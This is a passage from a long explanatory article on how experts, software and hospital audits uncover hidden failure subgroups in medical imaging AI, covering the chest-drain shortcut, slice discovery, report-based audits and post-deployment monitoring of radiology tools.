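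The three AUCs are not quite consistent. If the researchers compared both groups with the same X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC should be the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. That average is 0.91. It would be 0.87 only if about 59% of cases had drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used later annotations by non-experts, which show drains in 63% of the collapsed lungs in the dataset's official test set. The two studies may not have used the same test images. Either way, the model performed much worse on patients without drains.

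Patients without a drain matter most because a model is most useful when it finds a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed. A drain shows that a doctor has already found the collapse and started treatment. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator who saw only the overall result might approve a model that often misses patients without a drain.

### Subtle fractures and worn joints

For two other models, the radiologist labelled subgroups across the data instead of starting from the errors. One was the hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994, which missed about 12 of 643 fractures. The table shows some of the subgroups, with the number of misses worked out from the published sensitivities:

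| Fractures | Number | Sensitivity | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% | about 12 |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% | about 4 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% | about 7 |
| Pertrochanteric (just below the neck) | 319 | 99.7% | about 1 |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 100% | 0 |

Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but more than half of the misses. Some may also have been subtle, since "cervical" describes a fracture's location and "subtle" describes its appearance. Both weaknesses were statistically significant, but their size is less certain because a sensitivity of 90% measured on 38 fractures has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

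The other model was trained on MURA, a public collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for X-rays showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, or worn joints. The labels partly explain this gap. When the radiologist reviewed the images, only 60% of those with worn joints were labelled "abnormal", compared with 85% of those with hardware and 92% of those with fractures, so the model's training included many worn joints labelled "normal".

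Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out of their reports findings that make no difference to the patient. They also think the model's weakness on worn joints is unlikely to cause harm, because the condition is rarely urgent or unexpected. The AUC gap between patients with and without drains was about as large as the gap between the best and worst MURA subgroups, but only the first is dangerous, and it takes medical knowledge to recognize that.

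### Three ways to use an expert's time

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three procedures for finding hidden subgroups:

| Procedure | What the expert does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schema completion | Lists the important subgroups and labels each test case accordingly | Any subgroup not on the list |
| Error auditing | Reads the model's mistakes and looks for a pattern | Rare subgroups, and patterns the reader does not recognise |
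| Algorithmic measurement | Examines groups of cases that software has put together | Subgroups that the software does not separate |

Schema completion takes the most labelling, but a professional body could draw up the list of subgroups once, and all developers would then report results for the same ones. The list would need updating, because new treatments and diseases can change what appears in the images.

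Error auditing needs far less reading. At a minute per film, labelling all 643 hip fractures would take nearly 11 hours, while reading the 12 misses would take 12 minutes. Since about seven of the misses were in the same part of the bone, a radiologist might well notice the pattern. But the model also missed about one of 29 fractures lower down the thigh bone, and a rare and dangerous subgroup like this may produce too few errors for an expert to notice a pattern.

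The expert must also be able to see what the errors have in common. A chest drain is easy to spot, but an expert can easily miss the small differences in contrast and sharpness that revealed the labels in a COVID-19 dataset. When the labels come from software, some of the apparent errors will be cases where the model was right and the software was wrong. Reading these cases shows how far to trust the measured error rate, though it doesn't reveal a weakness in the model.

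### A commercial model that passed the test

The drain problem is avoidable. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled each of about 2,560 X-ray studies, making about 7,700 readings in total, with access to written reports, earlier and later images, and any CT reports.

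The product's AUC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. For *tension pneumothorax*, in which the collapse pushes the structures in the middle of the chest to one side, the figures were 0.997 and 0.998. The researchers had decided that a drop of more than 0.05 would be clinically significant. The largest drop in any subgroup was 0.013, for ordinary collapses in patients who were lying down or half sitting.

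The result for patients without drains is fairly strong evidence because the researchers removed everyone with a drain from that comparison, including those without a collapsed lung. A model that could only detect drains would have had an AUC of about 0.5. But only 65 patients had an ordinary collapse and no drain, and the study doesn't report how many of them the product would miss at the cut-off a hospital uses.

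The product's maker, Annalise.ai, funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of the nine was among the three radiologists who labelled the images. Oakden-Rayner was also an author and declared no conflict of interest. The test images came from the same population as the training images, so the study could not show whether the product would do as well at other hospitals. Seah and colleagues call for outside tests.

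They suggest that detailed training labels made the difference. Body position was the only subgroup they tested that was missing from the training labels, and it showed the largest drop. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the drain labels.

### Letting software sort the cases first

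Software can reduce how much experts have to read by grouping similar cases first. Just before it gives an answer, an image model has reduced the image to a list of numbers, called its *internal features*. Images that the model treats alike have similar lists. *K-means clustering* divides the images into a chosen number of groups, k, putting each image in the group whose average list is closest to its own.

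Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided all the test images with a collapsed lung this way into two, three, four and five groups. Each time, they considered only groups of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose groups were furthest apart. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with more errors and 84% of those in the group with fewer. A radiologist who looked at 20 images from each group would see drains in about three of the first group's images and 17 of the second's, so 40 images could be enough to suggest the problem.

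The method failed on MURA, where hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, and worn joints appeared in 12% and 8%. A likely reason is that a model that relies on drains must represent them in its internal features, so images with drains end up close together. If a model has learned to ignore worn joints, its features need not separate images that show them from other images.

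*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses features from a separate model, trained to match images with text, to find groups of similar images on which the tested model makes the same kind of error. It then compares each group with thousands of phrases and suggests the best match as a description. Such methods are called *slice discovery*, where a slice is a group of cases that share some characteristic.

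To test Domino, the researchers created 1,235 problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each problem, existing labels identified at least one subgroup on which a model did badly. The subgroup was rare in the training data, had many wrong labels, or lacked a cue that usually accompanied the condition, as with drains. Domino found 36% of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first suggested description was correct for 35% to 41% of subgroups, depending on the type of subgroup.

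Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the failures the researchers had set it to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security, and say developers should still run ordinary tests on accurately labelled data. A much simpler method did better than Domino's clustering on photographs where the failure came from a misleading cue. It sorted the images into correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct negatives, which is also how an expert would begin an error audit.

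### What people make of the groups

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people can work out what a group of images has in common. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 everyday photographs and described where they thought an object-detection model did badly. All three students who saw one of the sets suggested that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza.

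The researchers then found other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object. They could test 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of the descriptions based on groups from Domino, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for randomly chosen errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

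Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a group. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the software selects errors, so it can gather the few photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong even if the model gets most such photographs right. All three students who saw a group described it in equivalent terms only 25% of the time.

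An expert's suspicion therefore needs testing on cases chosen without regard to the model's answers, as the radiologist did by labelling every collapsed lung. Software can help experts form a suspicion faster, but they still need to test it. The students could easily recognise everything in the photographs. Radiologists reading X-rays would know more about their subject but might have to spot subtler similarities, so their success rate could be higher or lower than the students'.

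### Replacing the radiologist with a language model

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Goodfire, asked a language model to judge which features were shortcuts. They chose 1,152 CheXpert X-rays on which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal features into simpler parts, most of them inactive on any given image. It produced 12,288 parts, and they kept the 120 that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from those without.

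Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each part responded to and scored it from 0 to 10. With one prompt, it scored whether the part detected a tube, drain, catheter or line. With a more general prompt, it scored only whether the part detected something that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. Claude had no drain labels with either prompt. With the general prompt, 38 parts scored 8 or more. Some of these responded to drains and others to heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image or the image border.

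The researchers used the high-scoring parts to train a classifier not to rely on these cues. They tested it on four groups of patients, divided by whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain. After ordinary training, accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%. Training on data in which drains were equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung raised this to 56.0%. Several versions that used the language model's choices did at least as well. Each group had only 25 test patients, which gives a margin of error of about 19 points, so small differences between the successful versions could be due to chance.

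Although the language model did not need drain labels, Fel and colleagues needed them to choose the training images, balance the 600 images from which they worked out the correction, adjust the settings and measure the result. The drain is one of the best-known shortcuts in medical imaging, so the language model's training text may have described it. The heart-monitor leads and printed text are better evidence that the model can recognise shortcuts in general, although the experiment did not measure how much the classifier relied on each.

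Once someone has named a suspicious cue, very few labels may be enough to find it throughout a dataset. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) labelled ten images for each combination of diagnosis and cue, or 40 per dataset. They averaged the features of the 20 images with the cue, did the same for the 20 without it, and gave every other image the label of the closer average. These inferred labels had an AUC of 0.97 for medical devices in CheXpert and 0.81 for rulers in skin photographs.

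The inferred labels helped even with a simple correction. On CheXpert, giving more weight to rare combinations of diagnosis and device raised the worst group's accuracy from 35.6% to 71.0%. SpurCon's more elaborate training added only two more percentage points. The researchers are engineers, and they labelled the 40 images themselves. Specialists' time is therefore better spent deciding which cues to suspect than marking cues that anyone can see.

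### Do these methods find anything new?

The chest drain has become a standard test for methods that find or remove shortcuts, partly because researchers already have drain labels for parts of several datasets. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses drains in two datasets to test another way of removing shortcuts. Success on this test shows that a method can deal with a failure that a radiologist has already described, but not that it would have found the failure in 2019.

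Many of the drain labels now come from software, which adds another source of error. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* used a drain classifier trained on a labelled part of CheXpert. The classifier had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers used only its most confident predictions on the rest. Pedersen and colleagues relied on software for ChestX-ray14 images without a collapsed lung. They checked five of the images themselves and found drains in three that the software had labelled as having none. The software also labelled 46% of the test images without a collapsed lung as having drains, which looks far too high.

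Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model trained on images and text. Its AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than in the 2019 study. However, they also split the patients without a collapsed lung by whether they had a drain. With that split, a model that detected only drains would score about 0.5 in both groups, so a small gap does not rule out the shortcut. The better test is whether the AUC among patients without drains is high enough, as it was in the study of the commercial product.

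Other recent work still needs an attribute that someone already suspects and has on record. This is true of OSCAR, which combined heatmaps across a whole dataset, and of its extension in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026). The extension groups images by where a shortcut appears, since a model may use different parts of different images. An auditor can then inspect the groups with the most errors.

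In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues looked for groups of images that nobody had labelled. They used a version of the Domino method on 22,281 chest X-rays from CheXpert to test a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model's accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Splitting the results by 20 recorded attributes revealed no group with accuracy that low. In skin photographs, the method found a group of 738 lesions on which a cancer model was right only 5% of the time.

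The 5% accuracy is less alarming than it looks. Of the 738 lesions, 721 were benign and 17 malignant, so calling them all malignant would have been right about 2% of the time. The group evidently consists mostly of false alarms. The method groups images partly by the model's answer, and nearly all lesions in the dataset are benign, so any group that the model calls malignant will have low accuracy. A dermatologist might still find that these lesions have something in common, but the low accuracy does not show that they do.

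Bissoto and colleagues showed that the method could recover a failure they had planted. They added a hospital tag to some X-rays and gave the software no information about the tag, and it found groups whose accuracy matched that of the affected images. They point out that for real images, there is no list of the true hidden groups to check the results against.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* groups X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail, which depends partly on the equipment, rather than by the model's answers. AUC varied up to nearly twice as much between these groups as between random groups of the same size with the same share of positive cases. AUC was often lower on the most unusual images, but in some datasets it was higher. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the results, so a radiologist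 might see nothing wrong in a group where the model does poorly. An engineer who knows how X-ray machines process images may be a better person to ask.

No specialist in either study identified what a weak group had in common and confirmed it on new cases. The test with students is better evidence that grouping can lead people to real failures that nobody planted, but it used everyday photographs. In medical images, these methods have mostly rediscovered failures that researchers already knew about or had created. A hospital could reasonably use the methods to decide which errors a radiologist should read first, but it would be a mistake to be reassured if they find nothing.

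### Expert grading of written advice

Many expert fields have no test, like a biopsy or scan, that can confirm an answer, so experts have to judge the text itself. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management. The specialists wrote 413 questions based on real cases from European companies and listed 5 to 10 things that a good answer to each question should include.

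Two specialists independently graded each answer from six leading AI models, without knowing which model wrote it. They checked each answer against the checklist, scored it on five qualities such as reasoning and knowledge of local rules, and ranked the answers. Each specialist needed about five hours to grade the six answers to a question, so the whole test took more than 4,000 hours. An answer counted as solving the task if it met at least 60% of the checklist and scored at least 3 out of 5 on average.

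Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and the weakest model, Mistral Large, solved 18.4%. For 33 questions, the specialists who wrote them also answered them. Their answers solved 92.4% of the tasks, and graders ranked them above every model's answer 74% of the time.

Two features of the test make the models look worse than they might in ordinary use. Each question or its checklist had to be revised, about 30 times on average, until a smaller AI model met no more than 60% of the checklist, so the questions are ones that AI models tend to do badly on. The people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. Answers from other specialists would have been a fairer comparison.

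The specialists often disagreed. When two of them ranked the same answers, they put about 67% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed somewhat more when the ranking came from the checklist. An AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with individual specialists more often than the specialists agreed with each other, and it put the six models in the same overall order. But it exaggerated the differences between models, giving the best one 4.54 out of 5, compared with the specialists' 4.14, and the worst 2.72, compared with their 3.04.

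Arnal and colleagues conclude that no automatic measure can match human grading. Their results support this for the scores themselves, but the judge's scores would have been good enough to rank these six models. A small sample of expert grades could also correct those scores, just as expert labels correct proxy labels for X-rays.

The specialists' work revealed less about what the models get wrong. Reasoning was the weakest of the five qualities, but Arnal and colleagues left an analysis of the types of failure to future work. The specialists had already marked which checklist items each answer missed, so someone could start by looking for similar missed items across many questions. Rereading all of Fable 5's roughly 178 unsuccessful answers would take one specialist about 150 hours. The researchers calculated that 150 questions would have been enough to rank the models reliably, and grading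 the other 263 took about 2,600 hours.

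## Compare a model in use with the written reports

Experts can only look for a pattern in a model's errors once they know which answers are wrong. Hospitals can find many of the errors with little expert time by comparing the model's answers with the radiologists' reports and having an expert look only at the scans where the two disagree.

### How a report-based audit works

The Royal College of Radiologists describes such an audit for a tool that detects collapsed lungs. Software searches the reports for "pneumothorax", ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares each report with the tool's answer. An expert then looks at the scans where the two disagree. Where they agree, nobody looks at the scan again, and the tool's answer counts as correct.

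The college suggests doing this first in shadow mode, while clinicians can't see the tool's results, and again once the tool is live. In shadow mode, the audit also shows how much the tool could help. Staff count the collapsed lungs that the tool flagged but the report missed, and divide that count by the number of confirmed cases.

Later audits track how often the tool and the reports disagree. In the college's example, a rise from 3% to 8% over two audits prompts a review of the affected cases. Staff may not need to know which was right in each case to detect such a change, as long as they keep using the same method.

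### Misses that nobody reviews

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 10,000 scans, of which 300 show a disease. The model flags 400 scans, and 240 of the flags are right, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 60%. If an expert reads only the flagged scans, the hospital can calculate the positive predictive value but finds none of the 60 cases the model missed. Those cases are among the 9,600 unflagged scans, and an expert reading a random sample of them would find, on average, one missed case per 160 scans.

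Reviewing disagreements is a much cheaper way to find misses, because the radiologists will have reported most of them. But it can't find a case that both the model and the radiologist missed. Suppose the radiologists miss 30 of the 300 cases and never report disease that isn't there. If their misses are unrelated to the model's, they overlook about six of the model's 60 misses, and the audit is nearly right. If both struggle with the same subtle cases, the audit makes the model look better than it is:

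| Radiologists' misses | Cases missed by both | Scans the expert reviews | Measured sensitivity (true value: 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, unrelated to the model's | 6 | 238 | 82% |
| 30, mostly the same subtle cases | 25 | 200 | 87% |
| 45, all on scans the model didn't flag | 45 | 175 | 94% |

Statisticians call this *partial verification bias*. It arises when the result of a test affects which cases someone checks. In the second row, the expert confirms 275 cases of disease instead of 300, and 240 of 275 is 87%.

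Hospitals run audits of this kind. A breast-screening service in Birmingham ran an AI tool silently for eight months alongside its usual two readers. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) lists the reviewed cases in two groups, those that the tool and the readers both recalled and those on which the tool and the readers disagreed, so cancers that both missed would be in neither group.

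A larger breast-screening study suggests how much this can matter. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography model on 115,973 women. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening, but 54.1% when they added cancers found over the following 39 months. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the screening, so not all of the drop comes from visible cancers that everyone missed.

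A hospital can estimate its shared misses by having an expert read a random sample of the scans that both the model and the report called normal. In the second row of the table, about one such scan in 380 shows disease, so an expert reading 1,000 of them would find two or three cases. That is too few for a precise estimate, but a sample of that size could still reveal a serious problem. Sampling more heavily from scans that the model scored just below its cut-off would probably find more cases.

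### When radiologists have seen the model's answer

Once a tool is in use, the report is no longer an independent check on it. A radiologist who sees that the model hasn't flagged a scan may look less carefully, as in the last row of the table, where the reports also miss 45 of the 60 cases the model missed. The model's measured sensitivity then rises to 94%, even though the model is no better than before.

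Radiologists may also accept false flags. If they accepted 60 of the 160, these would count as correct, and the measured positive predictive value would rise from 60% to 75%. The disagreement rate would fall to about 1.2%, compared with 2% in the second row. A hospital waiting for the disagreement rate to rise would think things were improving.

This would be hard to notice from the reports alone. If radiologists confirmed every correct flag but missed 45 unflagged cases, they would report 255 real cases per 10,000 scans instead of 270, a difference that chance could easily produce. Auditing in shadow mode avoids the problem but only covers the period before the tool goes live. Afterwards, a hospital could ask radiologists to record their own opinion on a random sample of scans before they see the model's answer.

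### Brain bleeds at 37 radiology practices

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) covers 332,809 head CT scans from 37 US practices. A tool from the company Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of them for bleeding inside the skull. ChatGPT-4 Turbo extracted the diagnosis from the radiologists' reports, and radiologists reviewed 200 randomly chosen cases to establish the right answers.

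In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025), all 200 cases came from the flagged scans. The review could therefore measure how often the flags were right, but not how often the tool missed a bleed. If the tool had missed a bleed in one in 1,000 of the other 319,240 scans, it would have missed about 320 bleeds.

In *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, Carey reports that the tool and the reports agreed in 60% of the reviewed cases. Another 3.5% were real bleeds that the tool found and the radiologists missed, and 0.5% were due to ChatGPT misreading a report. The rest were false alarms. If these are percentages of all 200 cases, about 64% of the flags were right, including seven bleeds that the radiologists missed. At that rate, the tool would have found about 475 such bleeds across all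 the flagged scans, but with a sample this small, the number could be anywhere from about 190 to 960.

That is good evidence that the tool helps some patients. But the study's figure for the radiologists' own sensitivity, 93.6%, applies only to scans that the tool had flagged, so it excludes bleeds that both the tool and the radiologists missed.

Reviewing flagged scans did help explain the false alarms. The odds that a flag was false were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, and nearly four times as high when the image contained artefacts (distortions caused by metal or movement, for example). The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only 200 scans, but a hospital with Philips scanners has good reason to check its own false alarms.

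### When the report is unclear

Flanders and colleagues also audited a bleed detector from another company, Viz.ai, on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. Nine language models read the summary at the end of each scan's written report. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of these summaries, mostly ones where the detector's result differed from the language models' majority result.

In 236 of the summaries, or 14%, the radiologists couldn't tell whether the patient had a bleed. Some summaries contained little more than "no change", which can't be interpreted without the earlier report. The researchers left these cases out, which may have removed some of the difficult ones. They also read only the reports, not the scans, so they couldn't check whether the reports were right.

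The detector's apparent performance depended on which language models supplied the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.52 against GPT-4o's labels and 0.57 against the majority vote of all nine models. A majority vote also gave the best labels overall in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, when radiologists checked 100 chest CT reports. Voting can remove mistakes that only one model makes, but it didn't help when most of the models mislabeled scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull because their instructions didn't explicitly exclude scalp swelling.

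### Lung clots at Emory

At Emory University in Atlanta, researchers compared two commercial tools with the results that their makers had submitted to the FDA. Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues, in *Beyond FDA Clearance*, used a language model, Llama 3 8B, to extract diagnoses from the reports of 8,966 scans for lung clots and 14,637 head scans from 2023:

| Tool and test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
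|---|---|---|
| Lung clots, FDA clearance | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| Lung clots, Emory | 80.3% | 98.0% |
| Brain bleeds, FDA clearance | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| Brain bleeds, Emory | 92.2% | 90.3% |

The lung-clot tool missed about one reported clot in five at Emory, compared with one in 14 in the clearance test. It also raised fewer false alarms, so a stricter cut-off may explain both differences. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for patients with and without clots, both sets of results correspond to an AUC of about 0.98. A lower cut-off might then restore most of the lost sensitivity, but would also cause more false alarms.

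Mistakes by the language model could also explain part of the drop. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 cases to study how such mistakes affect an audit. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and a diagnostic model finds all of them. If the language model also labels 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill, the audit expects the diagnostic model to flag 1,900 patients. It flags only the 1,000 who are really ill, so its measured sensitivity is 53%. (The paper's abstract gives this result for a 5% error rate, but the results section and the arithmetic match 10%.)

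This gets worse the rarer the disease is, because there are more healthy patients to mislabel for each ill one. In the earlier example, where 3% of scans show disease, mislabelling just 1% of the healthy patients would reduce the model's measured sensitivity from 80% to about 61%. When a disease is very common, the problem is reversed, and labels that miss real disease make the model's specificity look too low.

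Researchers at Emory had checked the language model on 250 reports of scans for lung clots and found no errors in its labels for whether a clot was present. If a tenth of those patients had a clot, about 225 of the reports were negative, and by the rule of three, the language model could still be mislabelling up to 1.3% of negative reports as positive. At that error rate, a tool with a true sensitivity of 93% would appear to have a sensitivity of about 82%. The real error rate is probably lower, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the whole drop. An expert could check by reading the roughly 180 scans where the language model labelled the report positive but the tool didn't flag a clot. The Royal College of Radiologists' method includes this step, which would catch nearly all labelling mistakes of this kind.

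### Which clots did the tool miss?

Dapamede and colleagues split the results by race, ethnicity, age and sex and found no important differences. Both tools had their lowest sensitivity in outpatients, at 77.5% for clots and 87.4% for bleeds. The 95% interval for clots ran from 58.8% to 85.0%, so the difference could be due to chance. A real difference would matter because a clot in an outpatient is more likely to be unexpected.

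The hospital had all these facts on record, but the researchers would have needed to extract them from the reports to find out whether the tool missed small clots more often than large ones. In *Evaluation of Llama2 and Llama3 for Automated Extraction of Ground Truth*, the same group tested five language models on this task. The best one was very good at extracting whether a clot or bleed was present. But across the five models, accuracy was only 25% to 61% for how deep in the lung's arteries a clot was, and 63% to 74% for whether a bleed was recent. The researchers concluded that none of the models extracted such subgroup labels well enough.

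Newer models can extract at least some details of this kind. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, used one to sort heart arteries into six levels of narrowing based on written reports. It matched expert readings of the same reports for 967 of 1,077 arteries (89.8%), and 103 of its 110 errors were off by one level.

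Their study also shows how much error remains after a model has read a report correctly. For 138 arteries, they had both the expert readings and the results of a later, more reliable test in which doctors inject dye through a catheter. For 42 of these arteries, the language model's reading of the CT report disagreed with the catheter test about whether the narrowing was serious. The model had read the report correctly for 38 of the 42. These patients had often been sent for the catheter test because a scan looked worrying, so disagreements would probably be less common in other patients.

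Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues also tested whether the language model's uncertainty could identify the errors. It helped find reports the model had misread, but it barely helped predict which reports the catheter test would contradict. A hospital could use the uncertainty to decide which labels to check by hand, but a label with low uncertainty can still come from a mistaken report.

### Watching how often a model flags

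Hospitals can also monitor a model without using the reports. The simplest signal is the share of scans it flags. This exposed the problem at the breast-screening site where an AI tool's recall rate tripled to nearly 50%. New software on the mammography system had changed the contrast and processing of the images while the tool stayed the same, so its old cut-off no longer suited them. After staff set a new cut-off, the recall rate returned to an acceptable level, and the tool remained highly sensitive to cancer.

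Kelly and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran Google's model silently at 12 screening sites in London. They had chosen the cut-off using mammograms from 2016, but the live mammograms were from 2023. In about the first two weeks, the model recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After they raised the cut-off, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so it still ranked them well, and a team that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

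Different types of machine may need different cut-offs, too. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a commercial tool on three types of mammography machine at Swiss screening sites. The 22,673 mammograms included only 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per machine type. That is a small number for choosing a separate cut-off for each type, so a hospital would need to keep checking its choice.

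More elaborate monitoring compares the whole pattern of a model's inputs and outputs with the pattern at installation. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from one scanner. A software update in week 6 pushed the outputs past an alert threshold in week 7. Staff paused the tool while they fixed how it prepared images, and the outputs were back to normal by week 10.

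When an AI tool is updated, staff can run the old and new versions on the same scans. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that measures lung nodules. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change decisions about follow-up. This comparison doesn't require expert labels, although an expert would have to determine which version was right.

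These signals can also change when nothing is wrong with the model. In the earlier example, the model flags 80% of the scans with disease and 1.6% of the others. If the share of patients with the disease went from 3% to 6%, perhaps because the hospital had opened a specialist clinic, flags would rise from 400 to about 635.

### Asking other models for a second opinion

A Stanford group developed a way to check individual answers instead of overall rates. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models of their own to detect brain bleeds. Each reads the same scan as the commercial tool, and the more of them disagree with the tool, the less a radiologist should trust its answer. The method needs no access to the inside of the commercial tool and no reference standard during use. The researchers tested it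 on 2,919 scans with a tool that the FDA had cleared:

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

At least one of the five models disagreed with the tool on 454 of the tool's 592 errors, or 77%. On the other 138, all five models made the same mistake as the tool. These scans mostly showed very subtle bleeds or features that looked like bleeding. Other figures in the paper imply that 117 of the 138 were bleeds that the tool and all five models missed.

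Alerting radiologists whenever a single model disagreed would be impractical, because the tool was right in 848 of those 1,302 cases. Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter thresholds. Their warnings worked well for scans the tool had flagged. For scans it hadn't flagged, the benefit depended on how common bleeds were. When 30% of patients had bleeds, the warnings improved accuracy by 3.4% and caused false alarms in 1.1% of cases. When 5% of patients had bleeds, the warnings improved accuracy by only 0.4% and caused false alarms in 1.4% of cases. The method therefore helps least with missed bleeds in places where bleeds are rare, such as outpatient clinics.

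The models also need thousands of labelled scans for training. The researchers used 18,370, though the benefit of adding more began to level off at around 10,000. They suggest that language models could extract the labels from reports, which would be much cheaper. But models trained that way could learn to ignore findings that radiologists tend to leave out of their reports.

In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that the method's performance varied by patients' sex, age and race. They also cite evidence that doctors are more likely to rely on an AI tool when it gives clear information about its confidence. Such information is useful when the confidence is justified, but on the 138 scans where all the models were wrong, it could make a radiologist more likely to accept the mistake.

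### Failures that barely change these signals

A rise in false alarms shows up quickly because most patients don't have the condition. *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a study published on Aidoc's website, compared the results of the company's lung-clot tool with the written reports on 11,999 scans. The tool and the reports disagreed on 373 scans, or 3.1%. When specificity fell by 2% to 3%, disagreements doubled or tripled, and the monitoring system could detect the change within about three weeks.

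A fall in sensitivity is harder to detect than a fall in specificity. Three weeks of scans in that study would be about 550 scans, including about 60 with clots, and would normally produce about 17 disagreements. A drop of 3 percentage points in specificity would add about 15, while a drop of 10 points in sensitivity would add only about six, even if the radiologists caught every clot that the tool missed. Six extra disagreements would be difficult to tell from ordinary variation, although the missed clots could be far more dangerous than the false alarms.

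The flag rate is even less sensitive to missed disease. Suppose a tenth of the 300 patients in the earlier example have an unusual form of the disease, and the model stops detecting it. The model would miss 24 more patients, but the share of scans it flags would fall only from 4.0% to 3.8%, which is within the normal variation for 10,000 scans. If it also raised 24 more false alarms, the rate wouldn't change.

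Most of these signals measure change since installation, so they also miss failures that were present from the start. A chest X-ray model that has always missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain would have steady flag and disagreement rates. Comparing it with other models might not reveal the problem either, because if they had learned from similar images and labels, they might also rely on the drain and give the same wrong answers.

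Reviewing the disagreements one by one is more likely to expose this failure. Radiologists will have reported many of the collapsed lungs that the model missed, so an expert would see those X-rays during the audit. If most of them showed no drain, the expert might notice, as the radiologist did in 2019. A hospital would lose that chance if software counted the disagreements and nobody looked at the images.

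## Check predictions against what happened later

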